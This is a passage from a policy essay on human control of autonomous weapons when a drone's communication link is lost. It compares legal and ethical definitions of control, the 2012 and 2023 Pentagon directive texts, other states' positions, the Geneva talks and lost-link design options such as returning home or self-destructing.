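Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against a stricter 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. The proposal asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They replied that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. If most weapons in history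 fail to meet ICRAC's requirements, they can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

This is a good objection to requiring an abort button on every weapon. It is less convincing for a drone that searches for an hour, because a rock is in the air for a few seconds and the thrower has normally chosen what to throw it at.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. If children were at the target, for example, the weapon should detect them, and it should act differently if their presence would change the human's decision. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to understand what it can do, and that others may hold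 them responsible for what it does. The two philosophers compare this to a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because they had earlier decided to drink.

Neither condition includes a link. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can be in control without being close to the event in space or time. But tracking must last until impact, whether it is a person or the machine that notices the children.

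The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doesn't consider a weapon autonomous if a person chooses its specific target (ICRC, 2021). Among weapons that choose their own targets, it wants to ban those that are unpredictable or that attack people. It would restrict the rest, partly by requiring effective supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate them. It had earlier called all three "absolute minimum requirements" (ICRC, 2019). The ICRC therefore wants human control to last beyond launch, but mainly for weapons that select their own targets.

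The United States prefers a looser phrase. Its Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording has not changed since 2012, according to the CNAS (2023) annotated edition of the directive. The wording does not specify when the judgment has to happen, so a commander could in principle exercise all of it before launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" as a fixed formula.

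Replacing "meaningful" with another adjective doesn't settle much. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another. Article 36 itself says that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open.

### Five cases

The differences are easier to see in particular attacks.

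| Case | Has a person chosen the specific target? | Is that person's information right? | Can the person still call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire-and-forget missile | Yes | Yes | No |
| A drone that loses its link after the operator marks a tank | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same drone, but civilians then arrive | Yes | It was, but no longer is | No |
| A drone that searches an area for a class of target | No | Only in general terms | Only while the link works |
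| A drone with a perfect link but a spoofed position or false video | Yes, by mistake | No | Yes |

The missile is the easiest weapon to count as under human control, since only ICRAC's standard clearly rules it out. Horowitz and Scharre count it as controlled because a trained pilot knows how it will behave. US policy classes such missiles as semi-autonomous. Article 36 would presumably accept one too, since a missile travelling at a kilometre a second takes only 40 seconds to reach an aircraft 40 kilometres away.

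The drone attacking the marked tank is much the same. Its operator has chosen the target and loses at most the last half minute or so to reconsider. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that "locking on" to a target chosen in advance does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A tank's military character also doesn't depend on who is using it, whereas a lorry may carry soldiers in the morning and a fleeing family in the afternoon.

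But this control depends on the guidance working. If the lock slips from the tank to a passing bus, the drone no longer responds to the operator's reason for attacking, so it fails the tracking condition. With a live link, the operator might see the mistake and steer the drone away.

#### When civilians arrive

Now suppose the operator marks the tank on an empty road, the link fails, and a bus pulls up beside the tank. The laws of war require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Article 36 relies on this rule. But the operator may never learn about the bus without the return link, and cannot call off the attack without the command link.

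Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the operator probably still had control, because the decision was informed and lawful when they made it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, control has probably failed, because the bus should change the weapon's behaviour but doesn't. The tracing condition may still hold, since the operator knew that the drone might lose its link and continue without it, so the operator may be responsible for the attack even though nobody can control it any longer.

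Whether the operator is to blame depends on what they could have foreseen. The ICRC asks users of autonomous weapons to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The same reasoning seems to apply to drones with a marked target, though the ICRC was not writing about them. If buses use a road every morning, an operator who marks a tank there at eight o'clock has taken a known risk of hitting a bus.

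The risk to civilians depends heavily on the length of the gap. Suppose civilian vehicles pass at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives in the 36 seconds a guided drone takes to fly its last kilometre is about 2 per cent. Over a 20-minute flight it is about 49 per cent. An army might reasonably accept having no link for the last kilometre but not for the whole 20 minutes.

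#### When the drone does the choosing

The user of a drone that searches an area for tanks chooses the area, the period and the type of target, but not the particular vehicle. The ICRC says the user must therefore judge in advance every strike the drone could make anywhere in that area during that period. That is feasible only within tight limits. Activating a weapon that targets troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could be expected to set it off.

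Article 36 worries that a single approval could cover too much. The law requires human judgment for each "attack". If an army counts a week-long search across a province as one attack, a commander can technically comply by approving it once. The ICRC rules this out by treating each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement among legal scholars about whether human judgment before launch is enough. Roorda thinks commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launch. Asaro wants a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

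The two philosophers agree with Roorda on the principle but doubt that commanders could do the work. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. His list includes whether the enemy could tamper with the drone or take it over, and whether the general's staff could deactivate it at once.

While this drone's link works, an operator can look at the vehicle the software has found and reject it. Without the link, no human will ever judge that particular vehicle. Horowitz and Scharre's definition and the American phrase could both allow this if the commander knew enough beforehand. The Red Cross's proposals would also require supervision and a way to stop the weapon.

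#### A perfect link and false information

In the last case, satellite navigation spoofing has made a drone drift ten kilometres, and its operator believes it is above an ammunition depot. The operator can watch the video, redirect the drone or call off the attack until the last second. But the screen shows the wrong place name over video of a group of warehouses, and nothing prompts the operator to stop. False video would have the same effect.

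This attack fails both Article 36's requirement for accurate information and the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that wrong sensor or position data has caused many air crashes, and that human reasoning from such data is bound to go wrong. It is less clear whether the attack fails Horowitz and Scharre's standard, which requires operators to have sufficient information "given what they know". An operator with good reason to trust the screen may have acted lawfully without real control over what the weapon hit.

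Under most of these accounts, a working link is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The operator who marked the tank had control during the last half minute without a link, while the deceived operator had little control despite having one.

### Is approval of every strike dead?

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026) that the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine".

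He argues that such approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator who is not overloaded, and that the war has undermined all three. Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where moving is close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, so human involvement in an attack often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from the target. Where the link still works, operators report more attacks than they can properly review.

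Carey admits that fibre-optic drones can provide a link that nobody can jam, and that deliberate approval still works where there is less interference. But he thinks a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "is worse than none at all". An operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds, he writes, is often only "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He would have commanders make the important decisions earlier, by setting where and when a weapon may act alone.

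His argument about links is the weaker half of his case. Fibre-optic drones can already reach much of the zone he describes. His example of a link that fails after lock-on doesn't support his claim either. In that case, a person has already approved the strike a few hundred metres before impact. The failure takes away the ability to supervise the final seconds, which crews of fire-and-forget missiles never had.

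His case is stronger for drones that hunt mobile targets far behind the front, because their links are likely to fail before anyone has seen the target.

His argument about attention doesn't depend on jamming. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. The operator then has 30 seconds for each decision, even if every link works perfectly. Ukraine's plans for fewer operators and more drones would shorten that time.

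Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that approval of this kind can be empty. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Although a human fires the weapon, they call this control "far from meaningful". Article 36 makes the same point in its second premise.

Hurried approval can still be better than none. If software proposes 100 targets and 20 are wrong, a rushed operator who catches only 5 of the errors still prevents 5 bad strikes. Carey would be right that it's worse if the operator's presence made everyone else careless, for example if engineers accepted 30 wrong targets instead of 20 because a human would check them. He gives no evidence on how often that happens.

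### How much operators can review

Claims about overload are stronger than the public evidence for them. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on lessons from Ukraine, reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still check the targets and decide what to attack. It raises the question of when exhausted analysts start merely to "rubber-stamp" the results, and says this has already happened in Gaza, but gives no details.

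Twelve thousand detections a week is one every 50 seconds, too many for a single analyst to check. But 100 analysts working 40 hours a week would have 20 minutes for each, and many of the detections will never lead to an attack. We can't tell from the figure whether analysts are overloaded without also knowing how many there are and how they share the work.

The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. That is sensible, but a high rate can also mean that the software is accurate. If 98 of 100 proposed targets are genuine, a careful reviewer will approve those 98. An army could test whether operators are reviewing carefully by adding known false targets during exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

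*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined incidents in which four such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. It found that automation had moved crews from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". A crew may have little to do for hours, then have only seconds to find out whether the system is wrong.

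One of Horowitz and Scharre's cases is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Horowitz and Scharre cite the deaths in the Patriot incidents as a real example of a machine hitting targets that its human controllers had not meant to attack.

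On the *Vincennes*, people misread data that was largely correct, so keeping a person in the decision did not save the aircraft. The Patriot crews, by contrast, needed to question the machine and didn't do so in time. In neither case had an enemy cut the crew off from its weapon. Bode and Watts chose these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often supervision succeeds.

### The case for keeping a person at the point of attack

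Supporters of human approval at the point of attack were not answering Carey directly, but they draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem. They argue that if people can't keep up with the weapons, the weapons should be slowed down. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input "cannot substitute for this control in use" and that autonomous weapons may have to operate at human speed.

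Bode and Watts also think control at the moment of use is decisive. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the targets it selects. They should also be able to abort. Only the ability to abort depends mainly on the link. Understanding the system depends on training, and the other two requirements depend on good information and time.

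This position has a coherent answer to overload, which is that an army may attack only as many targets as its people can properly examine. Some genuine targets will then escape. A commander could often accept that when attacking vehicles or buildings, but it is much harder to accept when the targets are incoming drones. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which does not need a person to approve each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

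The ICRC has a different reply to the claim that machines may do better than tired people. Since people use autonomous weapons too, it thinks the right comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen. In its view, people in the second group face all the same difficulties and know less about what they will hit. This argument is persuasive for attacks in a town full of civilian traffic, but less so for missiles over open sea, where hardly anything else looks like the target.

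CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that faster targeting can make human judgment "increasingly procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Carey would agree, and he wants people to reflect before launch because he thinks they can't reliably do so afterwards. His opponents fear that a judgment made before launch will be too general, since nobody yet knows which vehicle the weapon will find or who will be standing beside that vehicle.

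### What disappears with the link

If the link fails after the operator has chosen a target, the operator can no longer change that decision, but a human still made it and remains responsible for it. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the weapon selects the target itself unless it breaks off the attack.

The power to change one's mind is only useful if the operator learns something new, has time to think about it and can get an order through. A frozen picture keeps the operator from learning anything new, a drone two seconds from impact leaves no time to think, and a jammed receiver blocks the order. An operator may therefore lose this power while the command link still works.

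An operator may use the link because the facts have changed, as when a bus stops beside the tank. Article 36 points out that the commander's intention may also change. For example, a general may learn that the tank belongs to an ally, or a ceasefire may begin while the drone is in the air.

Onboard software could handle some changes that a drone's sensors can detect. A drone that recognises buses could be set to turn away from them, and would then respond to its operator's reasons without hearing from the operator. But its cameras could not detect that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Somebody would have to send the drone that news, or have kept its flight short enough that such news was unlikely to arrive after launch.

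## What directives and treaty talks say about a lost link

If a link fails before anyone has chosen a target, someone must already have decided whether the weapon may choose one itself. Governments can leave that decision to designers and commanders or settle it in a written rule. The United States had such a rule in Directive 3000.09 from 2012 until 2023, when the Pentagon rewrote the directive and dropped the rule. Few other governments have published anything as specific, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have not yet produced a treaty.

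### The sentence that the Pentagon dropped

The Department of Defense published the first version of the directive in November 2012 and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. One sentence dealt with lost links. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, to be designed so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

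Under that rule, a drone that lost its link after the operator had marked a tank could still finish the attack, but it could not look for a different tank. The rule also covered degraded communications, so the same limit applied if the video feed was only stuttering.

The Department of Defense's 2023 version has no such sentence, and no other clause in it specifies what a weapon must do when its link fails.

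The 2023 text requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. This clause is not a replacement, because the 2012 text already contained the rule for time. The revision added the area, along with other operational limits. Scharre (2023) led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his annotated edition of the directive, he concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

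The 2012 text required a weapon that had run out of time to "seek" operator input, while the 2023 text requires it to "obtain" that input. A jammed drone can seek input without obtaining it, so the newer wording more clearly obliges it to stop. The older wording probably implied that the weapon needed a reply too, since it had to seek input "before continuing".

The stop-or-ask rule applies only when the weapon reaches one of its limits. Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone that selects its own targets, and a commander sends it to search a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for 30 minutes. If its link fails after five minutes, the rule does not require it to break off, so it may keep searching for another 25. At 100 kilometres an hour it flies about 42 kilometres in that time, and if its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it searches about a fifth of the square with nobody able to stop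 it. When the 30 minutes are up, it has to end the attack because it can no longer ask an operator whether to continue.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link on a semi-autonomous weapon carried by an uncrewed platform | The weapon must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Attack that exceeds its limits | Time limit only; stop or "seek" operator input | Limits on time, area and other conditions; stop or "obtain" operator input |
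| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group; a type of target does not count |
| Supervised autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also those at a distance from the people they defend, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Enemy interference | Guard against "loss of control" to unauthorised parties | Guard against unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation" |
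| Jamming and spoofing | Listed as causes of failure | Listed as causes of failure |

### What the change means for a designer

A company might want to sell the Pentagon a drone with two modes. An operator selects the targets while the command link works, but if the link fails, the drone starts finding and attacking targets on its own.

On the most natural reading, the 2012 sentence did not ban this design outright, although it appears to. Weapons outside the directive's standard rules needed approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. The hunting drone would have gone to those officials, who could have approved it.

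The company would face much the same process under the 2023 text, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Scharre notes that this wording is new, and gives the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes.

The deletion matters more for drones that were not intended to select their own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition one "intended" to engage only selected targets, but it may still engage others if it fails. The 2012 sentence also set out how the weapon had to behave when it lost its link, so testers could cite it and ask to see what the drone did with its radio switched off. Under the 2023 text they have to rely on more general duties, such as realistic testing against an enemy who takes countermeasures. A competent test programme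 should still include a lost link, since both versions list communications degradation, jamming and spoofing as causes of failure.

The old sentence also protected less than it seemed to. It allowed a weapon without a link to attack "specific target groups" that an operator had selected, but the 2012 text did not define the term. Under a loose reading, every enemy tank in a valley could have counted as one group, and a drone without a link might then have chosen among them for an hour. Since 2023, a group has to be a particular formation or flotilla, so a model of tank does not qualify. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) nevertheless finds it unclear how tightly a group must be bounded.

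Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, is a test case for both versions. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard software to identify and prioritise targets. If a drone had picked one bomber from a parked row that an operator had selected, it would have complied with both texts. If it had flown on to another row that the operator had never seen, it would have broken the 2012 sentence. Under the 2023 text, it would have been acting as an autonomous weapon, which is allowed only if somebody approved it as one.

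The senior review is hard to assess as a safeguard because the public knows little about it. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. An official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Any one of the senior officials can request a waiver under the 2023 text, whereas the 2012 text called for a joint request.

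### Supervisors who are no longer on the spot

A less noticed change may matter more for links than the missing sentence. Both versions let some supervised autonomous weapons skip the senior review if they defend against sudden or very large attacks and do not target people. In the 2012 version, this exemption covered weapons that protected crewed bases and platforms. Scharre points out that the crew were beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

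In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to defensive weapons located away from the base but connected to it by a network. It also exempted weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and for these it left out the condition that the attack be sudden or very large.

A supervisor on a ship can walk over to a gun and switch it off, but one who is 50 kilometres from an uncrewed boat can stop its gun only by radio. If an enemy jams the links, the gun may still be legally "operator-supervised" even though nobody is supervising it.

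The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its definition of failure lists jamming as a cause. Together, the two definitions suggest that the designer has to provide for a jammed link. The obvious provision is to have the gun cease fire when it loses contact with its supervisor, but an enemy could then disable the boat's defences by jamming the link before attacking. The directive does not specify which risk a designer should accept.

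An addition in the Department of Defense's 2023 definition of failure suggests that some risk is acceptable to keep weapons useful. Under this definition, minimising failure means making unintended engagements acceptably rare and limited, not ruling out all risk by holding fire every time. A drone that goes home at the first sign of interference would be very safe, but the Pentagon does not require that much caution.

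### No official explanation

The Pentagon does not seem to have explained publicly why it removed the lost-link sentence. The Department of Defense announcement attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and described the core of the directive as unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that one aim was to make the language clearer, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The legal site Lawfare also described the revision as clarification rather than substantial change.

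Human Rights Watch and Scharre do not explain the omission either. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and asked an official about several changes, but did not discuss this one. Scharre said he would comment only on the most significant changes and did not mention it, which suggests he did not think it very important.

The most likely reason is that the drafters thought the sentence redundant, though this is a guess. Once the directive required senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, they may have seen no need for a separate rule on semi-autonomous weapons that become autonomous after losing a link.

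Horowitz has since hinted at another motive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025) lists the war in Ukraine among the reasons for updating the directive. He thinks the war showed that AI-enabled weapons were necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. He also expects that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An official who held these views might well have wanted to remove a rule that limited what weapons could do without a link. But Horowitz was explaining the whole revision, and he does not say that this is why the rule was removed.

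### Judgment without a loop

Some American officers have believed that the directive requires a person to approve every attack. In 2021, a colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he was "simply wrong".

Horowitz makes the same point about the current text. He says the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which he takes to mean that a person must make an informed decision before force is used. He would avoid the word "loop" altogether, because it implies continuous oversight that many ordinary weapons have never had.

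Horowitz's example is a future air-to-air missile used in a place without communications. A commander has authorised the use of force, and a pilot launches the missile. The missile then switches on its seeker, uses recognition software to find a target, and destroys it. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz thinks the two human decisions satisfy the directive, as they would for an existing radar-guided missile with a less capable seeker.

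That argument is fairly strong in open sky when enemy aircraft are the only likely targets. It depends on what the commander can know beforehand, which Horowitz accepts will vary. He thinks an autonomous tank would need much more oversight and narrower missions because it could meet a far greater variety of circumstances. This distinction is reasonable, but the directive does not make it.

Human Rights Watch objects that the revisers deleted several references to "control". One deleted phrase required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes takeover well. The official at the briefing said the revisers removed the word "for technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

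The deletion probably did not weaken the protection against takeover. The 2023 text still requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the danger of unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon. Interference is also a broader term than loss of control, because it covers a jammer that blocks an operator's orders without sending any of its own. The 2023 text also brings in the Pentagon's principles for military AI, including that people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Disengaging or deactivating a drone in flight again depends on a working link or on something the drone can do by itself.

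### The overdue revision

In memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again. Three months after that deadline, there is no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

The published memorandum does not mention jamming or lost links, but two of its general policies are relevant and support different approaches. One is that the White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring and correcting a remote weapon both require working links. A Pentagon lawyer could use this definition to argue for restoring the 2012 sentence, or even for something stricter.

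The same memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. This instruction is probably aimed mainly at software suppliers. Taken literally, it also covers jamming, which can degrade any weapon that needs a radio link, so it supports the case for weapons that can operate without one. The instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment could also encourage the Pentagon to shorten reviews and tests.

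A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether those countries knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked who at the Pentagon was responsible for dealing with harm to civilians.

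In his most original question, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent this. The scenario is plausible, since Lithuania has already accused Russia of using false navigation signals to push Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done this to an American weapon. None of his six questions covers what a weapon should do when its link fails.

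The Senate Armed Services Committee came closer to that subject in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
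- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Most of these are hard to satisfy when the link is lost. Under a strict reading, a weapon without a receiver could not comply, because nobody can supervise or take manual control of a weapon that cannot receive commands. Horowitz's missile would not comply either. A looser reading might count a timer that ends the attack as a way to "terminate", and treat supervision as something the weapon must allow when conditions permit. The Pentagon would have good reason to prefer the looser reading, because the committee also urges it to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

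The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. This could eventually show how often American weapons go wrong after losing a link, which nobody outside the Pentagon can judge now. Independent testing may suffer in the meantime. The committee wants weapons checked under realistic conditions, but the office it wants to do this faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

The committee's rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority included them in its draft. If Congress enacts them, the Pentagon could not remove them by rewriting a directive, which is how it removed the 2012 sentence.

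### Britain, NATO, Ukraine, Russia and China

Other governments mostly describe the human role in general terms, from which a position on lost links has to be inferred.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. A weapon that had lost its link could therefore comply if its limits were tight enough. The policy leaves officials to decide case by case how tight the limits must be.

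NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the similar American principle, it does not address what happens when the order to disengage cannot get through. STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, requires manufacturers to have a strategy for losing the command link. But the standard is meant to keep drones from crashing into people or other aircraft, and it does not cover the choice of targets.

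Ukraine has more experience of lost links than almost any other country, but no comparable Ukrainian rule appears to be public. Ukraine officially opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, which would rule out a drone that starts looking for its own targets when its link fails. But the widespread use of terminal guidance shows that Ukraine lets drones finish attacks on targets that pilots have marked. In practice, its position is close to the sentence that the Pentagon deleted. That position is less secure than a published rule would be, because officials and defence companies are discussing how to loosen the restrictions.

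Russia has argued in papers for the Geneva talks that each country should decide for itself how people control its weapons, and that direct control is only one way of doing so. It has also written that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change how an autonomous weapon operates, including by switching it off completely. The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 conflict with this second position. If they had no modem or other receiver, as Ukrainian specialists reported, nobody could have switched them off in flight.

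China's papers come closest to making the ability to stop a weapon part of a legal test. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. One is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. Others include indiscriminate effects and an ability to learn and extend its own functions beyond what people expect. The wording suggests that a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable. If so, a jammed link would not be enough to put a drone under the ban. Hardly any existing weapon would qualify, with or without a link, so China could support the ban without giving up anything its forces are likely to want.

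### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the talks' failure to reach their main goals partly to disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons.

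The members have agreed on some non-binding texts, including 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, countries that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing", among other risks. This covers forged orders and false positions, but not jamming, which involves neither hacking nor spoofing.

A report that the expert group adopted in 2023 is more relevant to lost links. In it, the group said that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. By 2025 the group was negotiating a longer draft, known as the rolling text because the chair kept revising it. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

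Limits on time and area have an advantage over a right to intervene, because a weapon can follow them without a command link. A cheap quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, so a drone can end its search after 30 minutes however heavily an enemy jams it. An area limit is less robust, because it depends on the drone's estimate of its position. If an enemy shifts that estimate by ten kilometres, the drone may search a village outside its area while its computer registers that it is still inside. The time limit can fail in a similar way if the drone takes its time from navigation satellites instead of its own clock.

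A limit set before launch stays the same even if a ceasefire is declared or a bus enters the target area. The Human Rights Watch proposals, which resemble those of many governments, would ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and weapons that target people. They would legally require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. Depending on how negotiators define control, this could require an operator to be able to intervene throughout the attack, or to have set narrow limits beforehand.

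A treaty that required the ability to intervene in every case would rule out most fire-and-forget missiles, which many armed forces already own and will not give up. If it required intervention only "where feasible", a government could argue that jamming made it infeasible, and the rule would lapse in the same conditions that push armies towards autonomy. Negotiators could avoid both problems by allowing a weapon to lose its link but forbidding it to select new targets afterwards, as the Pentagon did in 2012. Older treaties similarly require some mines to become harmless after a set time, without needing a signal from their owners.

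On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft the text, and that the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

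The experts may not finish before late 2028, and they may produce only recommendations. Until governments agree on something firmer, what a weapon may do after losing its link depends on the general laws of war and each country's own rules. The Pentagon can change its rules without a vote in Congress. Ukraine and Russia have published little that an outsider could hold them to.

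## What a weapon should do when its link is lost

An armed drone that has lost its link still has fuel, a warhead and instructions stored before launch. Depending on those instructions, it may fly home, land, circle and wait, make itself harmless, finish an attack its operator has approved, or search for a new target. Many designs combine these, for example by circling for ten minutes and then flying home.

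### Flying home, landing and waiting

A drone that flies home attacks nothing, and its crew can send it out again. An enemy who jams the link saves the target, but only while the jammer is running. The enemy may also find the crew by watching where the drone goes, so it is safer for the drone to return to a point some distance from them. The people most at risk are those under the drone's route and the soldiers who handle its live warhead when it returns.

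A drone that must be able to return when its link is lost has a shorter range, because it has to keep fuel for the way back. One that can fly 1,000 kilometres on one tank can reach a target 1,000 kilometres away on a one-way trip, but only 500 kilometres away if it has to fly back. It also has to know where it is to find its way back, which is a problem if the enemy is interfering with satellite navigation too.

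A drone that lands on the spot gives the enemy its hardware, its software and any keys stored in it, unless friendly troops hold the ground below. Its explosives also endanger whoever finds them. In June 2026 the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal reported that an Estonian had found a drone with its warhead in a field, probably a Ukrainian one on its way to attack Russia. It presumably crashed, but a deliberate landing would have left the finder in the same danger. Stopping works better for a ground robot, which stays where it is, but a sea drone drifts with the current once its engine stops.

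Circling gives the operator a chance to regain control of the drone and continue the mission. It also gives the enemy time to move the target or shoot the drone down. A Ukrainian unit has used jamming to keep Russian drones circling until they ran out of fuel. The drone therefore needs a second instruction for when its fuel runs low, or it will come down wherever it is.

### Disarming and self-destruction

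A designer can program the drone to disarm its fuze after losing the link, so that it crashes without exploding, or to blow itself up so that the enemy can't study it. In both cases the army loses the drone as well as the strike. This makes the recall dilemma worse, because the enemy can get the same result by jamming the link, without the key needed to forge an abort order. A drone that blows up over a town drops fragments on it, and a disarmed drone can still kill someone if it is heavy enough.

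A self-destruct mechanism can also go off by mistake. Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self-destructs unmanned Navy copter* describes a 2011 Pentagon test report on the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. An operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct procedure. The procedure had several steps, and the helicopter survived.

### Carrying on with the attack

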